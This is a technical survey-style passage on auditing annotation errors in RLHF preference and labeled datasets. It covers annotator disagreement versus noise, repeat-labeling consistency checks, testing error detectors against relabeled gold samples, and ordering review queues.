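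That conclusion goes too far. Chance alone would produce an overlap of roughly 0.11 to 0.15, so the items do matter somewhat. And with only two annotators per item, which items look ambiguous depends heavily on luck. The students never repeated a task in the same format, so nobody knows how much overlap there would have been if they had. The study does show that one disagreement between two people doesn't necessarily mean an item is ambiguous.

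Whether disagreement seems to come from items or from people also depends on the definition of an error. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) analysed the VariErr labels with a model in which the log-odds of an error are the sum of an effect for the item, one for the annotator and one for the occasion. They fitted it under two definitions:

| What counts as an error | Spread between items | Spread between annotators |
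|---|---|---|
| A label that differs from the consensus | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| A label that its author later rejected | 0.05 | 1.19 |

The spreads are standard deviations in log-odds. Under the first definition, errors depend mostly on the item, because people depart from the consensus on hard items. Someone who treats every such departure as an error will therefore mostly find difficult items rather than careless annotators. Under the second definition, errors depend heavily on the annotator and hardly at all on the item. A typical annotator would later reject about 7% of their labels, and one who is a standard deviation worse would reject about 21%, though these estimates are rough because they come from four annotators.

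Chew and colleagues also propose testing whether annotators share a single standard by looking at who accepts whose reasons. If everyone has trouble with the same items, the annotators probably share one standard that is hard to apply. If certain pairs keep accepting each other's reasons and rejecting those of others, the annotators probably have different standards.

### Asking the same person twice

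The labels for a single item can't show whether annotators disagree because some made mistakes or because their preferences differ, however many annotators the auditor adds. Suppose one response is better and each annotator has a 70% chance of picking it. Three annotators will then split two to one 63% of the time. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 70% of people prefer one response and 30% prefer the other. Three annotators will again split two to one 63% of the time.

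Asking annotators the same question twice can distinguish noise from real differences of opinion. If a 70/30 split arises because every annotator picks the majority answer with 70% probability each time, an annotator will give the same answer twice only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If it arises because 70% of annotators always prefer one answer and 30% always prefer the other, no one's answer will change. In general, if people contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, the disagreement is probably noise. If they are much more consistent with themselves than with each other, their views differ.

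Dsouza and Kovatchev's data allow a rough version of this comparison because each student judged every pair in both formats. In the rating format, the response with the higher score counts as the preferred one.

| Comparison | Same answer | Opposite answers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, both rating | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |
| Two people, both comparing | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |
| One person, rating and comparing | 60% | 12% | 0.50 |

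(In the remaining cases, only one of the two answers was a tie.) A student's two answers favored opposite responses in 12% of pairs. Two people with identical views who were this inconsistent would also choose opposite responses in about 12% of pairs, so differences of opinion may explain only a small part of the 14% to 19% rate between people. The change of format probably caused some of the inconsistency, so repeating the task in the same format would be a better test.

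Such repeats add little work. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. This is enough to spot someone who answers at random but not to rank people. For example, if an annotator gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats, the 95% interval for their consistency runs from 58% to 92%. The median annotator in Community Alignment would have had room for only about five repeats. With so few, the auditor can estimate consistency only for the whole group or for types of item. For preference pairs, reversing the order of the responses on half of the repeats also helps, because otherwise someone who always picks the first response looks perfectly consistent.

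A person can also be consistently wrong. Someone who thinks "helpful" means "polite" will give the same answers every time, so repeating the questions won't reveal the misunderstanding, though their written reasons might.

### Conflicting ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Most feedback datasets have no planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues used embeddings to look for accidental ones in two datasets, by finding similar prompts that the same person had rated. In PRISM, people score models' answers on a scale up to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful it would be to answer a prompt, from 0 to 100. The researchers counted two prompts as similar if their cosine similarity was at least 0.90 in PRISM or 0.70 in PluriHarms, and two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. Ratings were inconsistent in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms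 (35.7%).

The researchers then examined 44 cases in PRISM where the prompt, the response and the model were all identical, and sorted them into four categories:

| Category | Share | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion ("non-attitude") | 57% | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 32% | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
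| Measurement artefact | 9% | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled opinion | 2% | Agreement with a statement about people who lead insurrections | 63, 85 |

The researchers would handle each category differently. They would exclude or give less weight to ratings that don't reflect an opinion, ask better questions where people form opinions on the spot, and fix the rating task where it causes artefacts. They would keep genuine opinions, even unsettled ones.

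The classification of the 44 cases is less certain. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a plausible preference about a greeting. But carelessness would explain the "Hello" scores equally well. Four of their nine published PRISM examples include a score of exactly 50, which may just mean that someone left a slider in the middle. They reply that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks. That makes general carelessness less likely, but it isn't evidence against a momentary lapse.

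### How much of the inconsistency is real

Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs behind PRISM's 19.9% rate had identical responses. In the other 71, someone gave different scores to different responses, which is what a rater should do if one response is better. A robustness check in the same paper gives a rate of 54.9% at the same similarity threshold, but for 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and the larger set probably contains even more pairs with different responses. An auditor needs to know how often people changed their score for an identical response, and the 44 cases can't show this without the number of people who kept their score the same.

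The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, which were matched by embedding similarity, and four of these pairs differ in meaning. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and the other asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils. The second is more intrusive and deserves a higher harm rating. On these four pairs, 137 rating gaps exceeded 15 points, and 106 of them were in the direction that the researchers considered correct. So at least 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies" were reasonable judgements.

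The other three pairs are a fairer test because the researchers judged them equivalent. On these, 29% of the gaps exceeded 15 points and 17% exceeded 30.

| Topic of the two prompts | Average ratings | Gaps over 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 11% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 37% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 42% |

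One person rated the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0, but some gaps between the two ratings may be justified. The average ratings differ by 15 points, so many people must have found the first prompt worse. The first prompt tells the model to ignore alarms, while the second asks how to maximise power output, which some raters may have considered more legitimate. The app prompts are the best evidence of real inconsistency, because their averages are almost equal but more than a third of the raters changed their score by over 15 points.

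### The scale's ceiling and the 18.6%

Another problem is that large gaps are rare near either end of the scale, where ratings have less room to differ. Nearly everyone rated the Goldman Sachs prompts close to 0, for example. At the other end, someone who rates everything between 95 and 100 can never have a 15-point gap, so they look consistent even if they haven't read anything.

The claim that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts uses a different measure, which partly avoids this. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated

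inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / average variance of random sets of the same person's ratings

Someone who rates everything near 100 has a small variance both within themes and in random sets, so their score is about 1, the same as for random grouping. But the limits of the scale still affect individual themes. If the ratings in a theme average m on a scale from 0 to 100, their variance can't exceed m(100 − m). If a person's random sets have an average variance of 1,225 (a standard deviation of 35), a theme they rate at 95 on average has a variance of at most 475 and an inconsistency score of at most 0.39. For a theme they rate at 50 on average, the score can be as high as 2.04. People who consider a theme very harmful will therefore look consistent on it almost automatically.

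The ceiling of the rating scale could explain at least part of the main result, a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating. It also fits the finding that inconsistency varied much more between themes than between annotators. The floor has the same effect on people who rate a theme near 0, so the ceiling would have the larger effect only if most ratings are in the upper half of the scale. That seems likely, since 9 of the 14 prompts in the seven pairs had averages above 50. Ghafouri and colleagues don't discuss the ceiling. Comparing consistent and inconsistent annotators with the same average rating would test this explanation.

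The measure also counts legitimate distinctions as inconsistency. A theme contains both mild and severe prompts, so an annotator who rates them differently has a higher variance than one who rates them all as equally harmful.

The published 18.6% is hard to reproduce. The researchers split annotators at the median, so they removed half of them rather than a few unreliable ones. They then repeatedly drew five people per prompt and took the majority verdict. Compared with draws from all annotators, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they used only the consistent half, and for 11 when they used only the inconsistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 would be about 11%, and the 18.6% must use a smaller total or add the two counts together. The study also lacks a comparison with a random half of the annotators, which would also change some close verdicts.

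The average ratings of the two halves differ by 13.2 points. Filtering out one half would therefore shift the overall average by only about 6.6 points, not by over 13 as their abstract says.

### Fatigue and mood

People also contradict themselves because they are tired, distracted or upset. Chew and colleagues give the example of someone who marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true one time, which is correct, and as false another time. Such slips cause little harm if they are independent and don't lean towards a particular answer, because they mostly cancel out over many labels.

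*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes a bias that collecting more labels doesn't remove. Suppose rested annotators choose the warmer of two equally correct answers half the time, but exhausted ones choose it 80% of the time. If 30% of the labels come from exhausted annotators, the warmer answer wins 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 59% of comparisons. More labels only make the estimate of this figure more precise. If a whole team is under the same pressure, the shared bias will also raise agreement among annotators.

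This is a hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no measurements of it. They note that most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, with less from people who compare ordinary answers. An auditor with timestamps can test for it by placing the same items early and late in a shift. If annotators' choices drift in one direction, such as towards shorter or more comforting responses, the cause is probably their condition rather than their opinions.

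### Noise to average out or information to keep

Treating disagreement as noise suits questions with one right answer, such as whether a response contains a false date. If each annotator independently finds the right answer 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. In a two-to-one split, the odd label is wrong four times out of five, so keeping it would mostly preserve mistakes.

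Majority voting fails when people want different things. Collecting more votes on whether advice on a necklace should be 53 or 356 words long would show only which length is more popular, not which is right. In such cases, the useful information is the share of people on each side, which is lost when the votes are reduced to a single label.

Ghafouri and colleagues object to both views because both assume that every label expresses a preference. Preserving the spread of ratings for "Hello", for example, has no value. They also reject the idea that more elaborate noise models could handle the problem, because a label with no opinion behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on wording. Their warning against keeping all disagreement on principle is useful even if they overestimate how common the problem is.

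Whether to treat a minority label as a mistake depends on the item. On factual questions, a careful reader can usually identify the wrong label. On matters of taste or values, the auditor should presume that a minority label is legitimate unless the annotator withdraws it, contradicts it when labeling the item again, or has misread the guidelines.

### Whose views the model learns

Removing minority labels makes a reward model overstate how strongly annotators agree. If 70% of annotators prefer response A, a Bradley-Terry model trained on every label scores A higher than B by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If the model trains on majority votes among three annotators, A wins 78% of those votes and the gap grows to 1.29. If the auditor deletes every vote for B, the labels put no upper limit on the gap.

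*Diverging Preferences* found this kind of certainty in practice. One reward model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores, scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 apart when they agreed on a tie. When annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, the gap was 1.34, much closer to agreement on a winner than to a tie. The size of the gap did not help identify these split pairs, and ordinary reward models had an AUC between 0.40 and 0.49. Models that predict a spread of scores for each response did somewhat better, at 0.58 to 0.65 for the versions the researchers developed.

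Any method that serves both groups needs the minority labels, but keeping them isn't enough with an ordinary reward model. A still scores 0.85 higher than B, so a language model trained to maximise that score will tend to give A to everyone, including the 30% who prefer B.

Cleaning may also remove the same side of a disagreement each time. When annotators disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, a language-model judge favoured the complying response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. Using such a judge to clean preference data would gradually remove the views of people who want more caution. Filtering inconsistent annotators out of PluriHarms would have the opposite effect, because they gave lower harm ratings. A model trained on the remaining data would learn a stricter standard of harm that nobody had chosen.

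## Testing a detector against gold labels

An auditor tests a detector on the data under audit by asking qualified people to relabel a sample of the items, then comparing the detector's flags with their judgments.

### Two samples, relabelled blind

The auditor needs both a random sample and a sample of the items with the highest error scores. Gröger and colleagues had people judge the labels of the 50 most suspicious images and 50 random ones from each of four image datasets.

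| Dataset | Wrong labels, most suspicious 50 | Wrong labels, random 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Food-101N (dishes) | 72% | 34% |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions) | 54% | 12% |
| ImageNet (everyday objects) | 36% | 0% |
| DDI (skin conditions) | 22% | 32% |

The detector's 22% on DDI was no better than picking images at random, though without the random sample it would have looked like a modest success. On ImageNet, the random sample of 50 images contained no errors. That result is consistent with any error rate from 0 to about 7%, so it can't show what share of the errors the detector finds.

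The full procedure has four steps:

1. Draw the two samples, for example 300 items each, and shuffle them together.
2. Have at least two qualified people label every item from scratch, without seeing the original label, the error score or the sample it came from. For preference pairs, randomise the order of the responses and allow ties.
3. Settle conflicts by going back to the guidelines, and record how many there were.
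4. Compare the settled labels with the original ones, and calculate precision, recall and AUC.

Min and colleagues used nearly this design when they checked the 100 most suspicious HH pairs. Gröger and colleagues' reviewers didn't see the ranks but did see each label, which makes reviewing faster but can influence the verdict.

For the third step, *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, has two annotators work independently and then discuss their differences using the guidelines. Cases they can't resolve go to the teams that manage the data and finally to the algorithm developers. An auditor should avoid that last stage, because the people who build the models would then decide the hardest labels used to test them.

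Precision should be measured over the number of items people have time to review. If they can reread 2,000 labels, the second sample should be a random draw from the 2,000 highest-ranked items, since the top 100 usually have a higher error rate than the rest. The AUC should be calculated from the first random sample alone, because adding top-ranked items distorts it. This estimate will be rough, since with 30 wrong and 270 correct labels, an AUC of 0.85 has a margin of error of about 0.09.

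A detector with a low AUC can still be useful. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) tests a detector on images that people had mislabelled. The detector's AUC is only 0.61, but wrong labels are heavily concentrated among the 100 items it ranks highest. If there is time to check only 100 items, precision in the top 100 matters more than AUC.

An auditor who uses the gold labels to choose a cut-off, or the best of several detectors, needs fresh gold labels for the final test. Otherwise the score of the chosen cut-off or detector will be partly due to luck.

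### Precision when errors are rare

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and a detector catches 80% of the wrong labels but also flags 20% of the correct ones. It flags 800 wrong labels and 1,800 correct ones, 2,600 in total, so its precision is 31%. In general, if e is the share of wrong labels, r the recall and f the share of correct labels that the detector flags,

precision = r·e / (r·e + f·(1 − e))

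The same detector does much worse when fewer labels are wrong:

| Wrong labels in 10,000 | Labels flagged | Wrong labels among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,600 | 800 | 31% |
| 500 | 2,300 | 400 | 17% |
| 200 | 2,120 | 160 | 7.5% |

In the last row, people would have to reread about 13 labels to find one error. The AUC is 0.80 in every row because it doesn't depend on the error rate, so Klie and colleagues advise against using it for error detection and prefer average precision.

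A detector's published score is hard to interpret without the error rate of the test data. *SELECT* (2025), a detector for wrong transcriptions of text in images, reaches an F1 of 98.45% on a test set in which half the labels are wrong. If its precision and recall are about equal, it flags roughly 1.6% of correct labels. If only 2% of labels were wrong, the same rates would give a precision of about 56%, which would still be very good, but nearly half of its flags would be false alarms.

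The arithmetic also works backwards. An auditor who knows r and f can estimate the error rate from q, the share of all labels that the detector flags:

e = (q − f) / (r − f)

In the first row, this gives (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.10, which is correct. *Hard or Mislabeled?* uses this formula for image labels and marks one of its estimates as unstable. Its language-model judges had flagged only 1 of the 14 labels that a person considered wrong, so the denominator, r − f, was only 0.06. A change of one percentage point in q would therefore move the estimate by about 17 points.

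### Recall from the unflagged labels

To estimate recall, someone has to look for errors among the labels the detector didn't flag. In the first example there are 7,400 of these, and 200 are wrong. If people check a random 300, they should find about 8 errors but could easily find as few as 3 or as many as 14. Scaled up to all 7,400 labels, 3 errors would give a recall estimate of 92% and 14 would give 70%. Checking 1,200 labels would narrow the range to roughly 75–86%.

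If only 200 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, the unflagged labels contain just 40 errors. A sample of 300 unflagged labels then has about a one in five chance of containing no errors, which would make it look as if the detector had missed none.

Mistakes by the people who relabel the items can distort the results even more. Suppose they misjudge 5% of items at random. Among the 2,600 flagged labels in the first example, they would count 850 as wrong instead of 800, a small change. Among the 7,400 unflagged labels, they would count 550 as wrong instead of 200, because they would miss 10 of the 200 real errors but mark 360 of the 7,200 correct labels as wrong. The estimated recall would drop from 80% to 61%.

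Counting a label as wrong only if two people independently reject it brings the estimate back to about 79%. In practice the gain will be smaller, because readers often make the same mistake on the same item. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) simulates this by making some items hard for everyone. It also points out that nobody can observe the true labels of real data, so researchers have to substitute a panel's verdict or use simulated data.

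An auditor can sometimes stop checking early, but an ordinary 95% interval becomes unreliable if the auditor looks at it after every few items and stops when it seems precise enough. A confidence sequence is a wider interval that stays valid however often the auditor looks. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) applies one to 301,353 words from CoNLL-2003, 1.2% of which had a wrong label. A typical run reached its target margin after 281 checks. That many checks find only three or four errors, which is enough to show that the error rate is low but far too few to compare detectors.

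### Planted and natural errors

Planting errors is a much cheaper test. The auditor changes some labels on purpose and counts how many the detector finds. In the simplest version, the auditor picks a share η of the items at random and replaces each one's label with a different label chosen uniformly at random. With K possible labels, the probability that label a becomes any specific other label b is η / (K − 1).

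Detectors usually score better on random errors than on natural ones. Klie and colleagues' comparison includes two datasets with grammatical labels such as "noun" and "verb". The errors in one, GUM, are random, while those in the other, a set of tweets, are disagreements between two annotators.

| Method | Score | GUM, random errors | Tweets, annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | F1 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
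| Low held-out probability of the label | AP | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Low data-map confidence | AP | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Random ranking | AP | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Part of the gap may come from the tweets, which are harder to label, and some of the disagreements are probably legitimate. Natural errors aren't always hard to find. Ranking by held-out probability had an AP of about 0.70 in three sets of crowdsourced labels that experts had corrected, but only 0.17 in CoNLL-2003. On DDI, where Gröger and colleagues' top 50 was no better than a random sample, the same method had an AUC of 0.71 for randomly planted errors.

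Random errors are easier to detect because most of them fall on easy items. Suppose 80% of preference pairs are easy and 20% are hard, and a detector catches 95% of the errors on easy pairs but only 55% on hard ones. If the auditor reverses labels at random, the detector catches 87% of the errors. If annotators instead get 1% of the easy pairs and 20% of the hard pairs wrong, five-sixths of their errors are on hard pairs, and the same detector catches only 62%. Random errors also have no pattern for a model to learn, whereas a model can learn a real bias towards long answers because it repeats throughout the data.

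Biased errors make a more demanding test. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) trains a classifier, records how often it confuses each pair of classes, and makes the planted mistakes follow this pattern:

probability of a becoming b = η · exp(T_ab) / Σ exp(T_ak), summed over all k ≠ a

T_ab measures how often the classifier mistakes class a for class b. If T holds shares between 0 and 1, the simulated errors will be less realistic than intended. A class that the classifier picks by mistake 20% of the time is then only exp(0.2) ≈ 1.22 times as likely as one it never picks. Using the shares directly, without exponentiating them, would match the classifier's confusions more closely.

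A preference pair has only two possible labels, so the bias must come from which pairs the auditor reverses. These could be pairs in which the shorter response won, as in Min and colleagues' test, or pairs whose responses careful readers find close in quality.

Planted errors can also make a detector look worse than it is. If 10% of the original labels are already wrong, reversing preference labels at random corrects one wrong label for every nine correct ones it makes wrong. The test still counts all ten as errors, so even a perfect detector would reach a recall of only 90%. Planted errors are therefore most useful for finding bugs and discarding methods that miss even obvious errors. Precision and recall should be measured on natural errors.

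### How gold sets leave out hard cases

One way to get reliable gold labels is to keep only the items on which all annotators agree. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RMB*, a test for reward models, used such a set to check the scores that GPT-4 had given to responses. On random pairs from their helpfulness data, GPT-4 agreed with people 75.4% of the time. On the unanimous set, agreement was 84.7%. (The harmlessness figures rose even more, from 78.0% to 97.6%, but the prompts in the two samples were different.)

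Their annotators agreed with each other 70% of the time on helpfulness. With three annotators and two options, that makes only about 55% of pairs unanimous, so a gold set of only unanimous pairs leaves out nearly half the data. A detector is most likely to fail on the pairs left out. Other projects drop fewer items. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because annotators couldn't agree on the better output.

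Experts who label the same items often differ. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), people rechecked 5% of 1,331 preference pairs on legal questions without seeing each other's answers, and agreed about 80% of the time. With fewer than 70 pairs, the true rate could be from 69% to 88%. People also change their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their choices after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The researchers then tested models only on pairs where one response was "much better", which again removes the hard cases.

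Two checks of RewardBench's gold labels gave very different results. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), three doctoral students judged 50 tasks that leading models often got wrong, and their majority verdict matched the recorded label 98% of the time. Zhou and colleagues found only 74.8% agreement on random helpfulness pairs. Majority voting explains part of the gap, but if each person independently agreed with the label 75% of the time, a majority of three would agree only 84% of the time. The rest may come from the choice of tasks or annotators, or from whether the annotators could see the recorded label.

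### Errors in gold labels

Even questions with a provable answer can have wrong gold labels. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) audited two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. In each dataset, about 42% of the reference translations were wrong (117 of 275 in FOLIO and 42 of 100 in MALLS). The MALLS items came from a test set that its creators said humans had checked.

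Two reviewers trained in logic each went through half of the items and then checked the other's half. They disagreed about whether the translation was correct for 9.1% of FOLIO items and 7% of MALLS items, and settled these cases by discussion. They also reviewed 213 translations that instructors had already validated and found no errors. This is a good control because reviewers who are looking for mistakes may mark correct translations as wrong.

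With the corrected answers, the measured accuracy of Google's Gemma 4 on FOLIO rose from 50.9% to 74.2%. Two weaker models gained 11 and 13 points. The models also got a corrected list of the logical symbols to use, so the new answers may not explain the whole gain. Wrong gold labels would also lower a detector's measured accuracy. If the detector correctly flags a label that matches a wrong gold label, the test counts a false alarm.

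A random audit of the gold labels can show roughly how many errors remain. *LongBanana* (2026), a test for image generators, has 46,700 yes-or-no judgements by experts. Reviewers rechecked a random 5,604 and corrected 3.34%, which suggests about 1,560 errors in the whole set. But the full revision corrected only about 610 labels, or 1.3%. If the audit sample was representative, about 2% of the final labels are still wrong. These errors hardly affect the ranking of the generators, which stayed the same after the revision. But a 2% error rate in the gold labels would be far too high for testing an error detector on data where only 2% of the labels are wrong.

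Some gold sets have corrections only where a system disagreed with the answer key. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrects answers to questions about long documents by reviewing those where one system's confident answer was marked wrong, and it states that the overall error rate remains unmeasured. Recall measured on such a set is too high for any detector that resembles the system, because errors that both miss still count as correct labels.

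*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) makes a similar point about tests of cybersecurity knowledge. It flagged questions where at least half of the models gave the same answer and that answer differed from the key. Among the 998 flagged questions that were checked, the key was wrong and the models were right in 238, and both were wrong in another 16. The key was therefore wrong in about a quarter of the checked questions, but this is weak evidence about the error rate among unflagged questions.

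### When no single answer is right

Some relabelled items will have no clear answer. Forcing them into "right" or "wrong" hides this, so it is better to report a range. *Hard or Mislabeled?* lets its annotator answer "unclear" and calculates the error rate twice, counting the unclear labels once as correct and once as wrong. In the cybersecurity audit, another 91 flags were uncertain, so the flags' precision is between 25% and 35%.

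When people genuinely disagree, the gold label can be the share who prefer each response. If seven out of ten readers prefer response A, the gold value for the pair is 0.7, and the auditor measures how close the detector's predicted share is to that value. Even a detector that correctly predicts the share among all readers will usually differ from the gold value, because ten readers are only a sample. If 70% of all readers prefer A, the share among ten typically differs from 0.7 by about 0.14.

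*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) allows for this by dividing the scale into ranges called buckets. It counts the labels that are at least one bucket away from the average human judgement and those that are at least two away, and treats only the second group as certain errors. It also compares human experts with each other in the same way to show how large a difference is normal.

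Zhou and colleagues gave partial credit when testing reward models. If c is the confidence that the chosen response is better, a model earns c for preferring it and 1 − c for preferring the other. The new scores were no better at predicting how well the reward models worked in practice. This isn't strong evidence against partial credit, because the confidence came from repeated votes by two language models, which may be spread differently from human opinion.

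Comparing a detector with individual readers can also be misleading. If readers split 70 to 30 on every pair, two readers will agree 58% of the time, while a detector that always predicts the majority view will agree with a reader 70% of the time. The detector seems to outperform the readers, although it has only learned which answer is more popular. An auditor should therefore report the detector's agreement with readers separately for pairs on which nearly all readers agree and pairs on which they are split.

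## Choosing what to review first

A tested detector gives every label an error score, but people rarely have time to reread more than a small share of a dataset. The auditor therefore has to turn the scores into a review queue, an ordered list of items to check. Starting with the labels most likely to be wrong finds the most errors per check, but it isn't always the best order because some errors do more damage than others.

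### Three orders for five items

Suppose a queue has five items. The harm figures are the auditor's estimates of how much damage each label would do if wrong. Uncertainty is 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the probability of an error, so it is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1.

| Item | Probability of error | Harm if wrong | Probability × harm | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Cake recipe, chosen response is a non-answer | 0.90 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
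| B. Two poems of similar quality | 0.50 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| C. Dose of a children's medicine | 0.40 | 10 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| D. Date of a battle | 0.70 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| E. Recipe for a poison, labelled "harmless" | 0.15 | 20 | 3.0 | 0.3 |

If there is time to check only two items, the choice of order matters a great deal:

| Order by | Queue | Expected errors in first two | Expected harm removed |
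|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of error | A, D, B, C, E | 1.60 | 2.3 |
| Probability × harm | C, E, D, A, B | 0.55 | 7.0 |
| Uncertainty | B, C, D, E, A | 0.90 | 4.5 |

Ordering by uncertainty is mainly useful for improving the detector, which learns little from an answer it could already predict. It is a poor choice for correcting labels because it starts with items like the two poems, which may have no right answer.

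Multiplying by harm requires probabilities, but most error scores only rank the labels. The auditor can convert the scores to probabilities using the gold labels from the detector's test. If 30 of 100 gold-checked labels in a band of scores were wrong, every label in that band gets an error probability of 0.3.

The review order should also account for how long each item takes to check. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025), which describes the curation of 40 million preference pairs, reports that annotators needed between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair. If the medicine dose takes five minutes to check and the poison recipe takes one, the recipe should come first, because checking it removes 3.0 units of expected harm per minute, compared with 0.8 for the medicine dose.

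Harm can also depend on how close the two responses are. When Wu swapped the 30% of HH pairs with the narrowest score gaps, the smaller of two retrained reward models reversed its ranking on 40% of test pairs. Swapping the 30% with the widest gaps reversed 23%. This is a reason to give close pairs more weight, but many of them will turn out to be ties, and reviewing those won't correct any labels.

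### Ordering by a model's verdict

Brunello and colleagues used their corrected versions of FOLIO and MALLS, the two datasets of sentences translated into logic, to simulate reviews in different orders. A language model read each sentence with its translation and answered "yes" (correct), "no" or "?" (unsure or ambiguous). When it answered "no" or "?", it also proposed a correction. The simulated reviewer started with the translations for which the software couldn't read the model's answer, then checked those marked "?", "no" and "yes", in that order.

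To compare the orders, they plotted the share of correct translations against the share of items reviewed and measured the area under this curve, which is not the ROC curve used for the usual AUC. An area of 1 would mean every translation was correct before any review. The table shows the results for Google's Gemma 4, using the best prompt for each verdict-based order.

| Starting point and order | Area, FOLIO | Area, MALLS | Reviewed to reach 90% correct, FOLIO | Reviewed to reach 90% correct, MALLS |
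|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original translations, random | 0.787 | 0.790 | 76.5% | 76.2% |
| Model's own translations, random | 0.871 | 0.930 | 61.3% | 28.6% |
| Model's own translations, by verdict | 0.931 | 0.957 | 22.8% | 9.4% |
| Original translations, by verdict | 0.959 | 0.974 | 16.9% | 1.0% |

Ordering alone can't explain the results in the last row. In FOLIO, 42.5% of the translations were wrong, so even a reviewer who saw only errors would have to fix 32.5% of the dataset to reach 90% correct translations. That perfect order would give an area of 0.910. The published figures are better because the model's proposed corrections replace the original translations before anyone reviews them. An auditor who wants a person to confirm every change should expect a smaller gain.

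Comparing the two middle rows comes closer to isolating the effect of review order, although the model also corrected some of its own translations in the third row. The simulated reviewer never makes a mistake, which inflates the results for every order. A weaker model helps less. With GPT-4o-mini, reaching 90% on FOLIO required reviewing 46% of the items.

Prompts that told Gemma to assume a translation was wrong until it failed to find a flaw, or to answer "?" whenever in doubt, gave significantly worse results than neutral prompts. Checking the longest items first, which requires no model, found errors faster than checking in random order but was far worse than using the verdicts.

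### Predicting errors from annotators' behaviour

A detector can also predict whether a rating is wrong without predicting the correct label. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks* (Peters, Hashemi and Rae, 2023) describes this approach at Apple, where annotators used five levels, from "Perfect" to "Unacceptable", to rate how well a search result matched a query. The data covered 42,611 ratings by 751 annotators for music, video and app searches. Experts who had helped develop the guidelines had checked every rating.

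The researchers trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict which ratings the experts had overturned. Its inputs described three things:

- the task, such as how popular the query was and how closely its text matched the result
- the annotator, such as their experience and their error rate over the past 7 to 28 days
- the work itself, such as the rating given, the time spent and the position in the session

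An annotator's past errors and experience were among the strongest predictors. The AUC was 0.75 for music and 0.65 for apps and video. A single model trained on all three did about as well as separate models for each.

Even with this moderate accuracy, auditors checking the music ratings in the model's order would find 80% of the errors after about 3,000 ratings, 40% fewer than the roughly 5,000 they would need in random order. The advantage was largest at the top of the model's order, where the first 100 ratings were more than four times as likely to be wrong as average. The saving would be smaller for apps and video. If the error scores of correct and wrong ratings both follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.65 reduces the number of ratings to check by only about 20% when the goal is to find 80% of the errors.

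Using past error rates to choose what to review can create a feedback loop. If auditors mostly check an annotator's riskiest work, the recorded error rate will rise even if the person works as carefully as before, and the model will then select more of that person's work for review. Calculating past error rates only from randomly chosen checks avoids this. For preferences, the auditor also has to count only guideline violations as past errors. Otherwise, annotators with minority views will always be reviewed first.

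### Checking preferences made by a model

Many preference datasets contain choices made by a language model, and the auditor has to decide which of these people should check. Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, score each unchecked pair on four properties:

| Property | Measure | Highest for pairs that |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 1 − \|2q − 1\| | People may or may not agree with the model on |
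| Influence | p(1 − p)(‖z‖² + 1) | Could change the agreement predictor most |
| Novelty | 1 − highest cosine similarity to a checked pair | Differ from everything checked so far |
| Inflow | Support passed on from similar trusted pairs | Lie close to many trusted pairs |

Here p is a small network's first estimate that a person would agree with the model's choice, q is the estimate after taking similar pairs into account, and z is the network's embedding of the pair. AURA rescales each property to between 0 and 1, takes a weighted sum, and sends the highest-scoring pairs to people. Their answers update the estimates for the next round.

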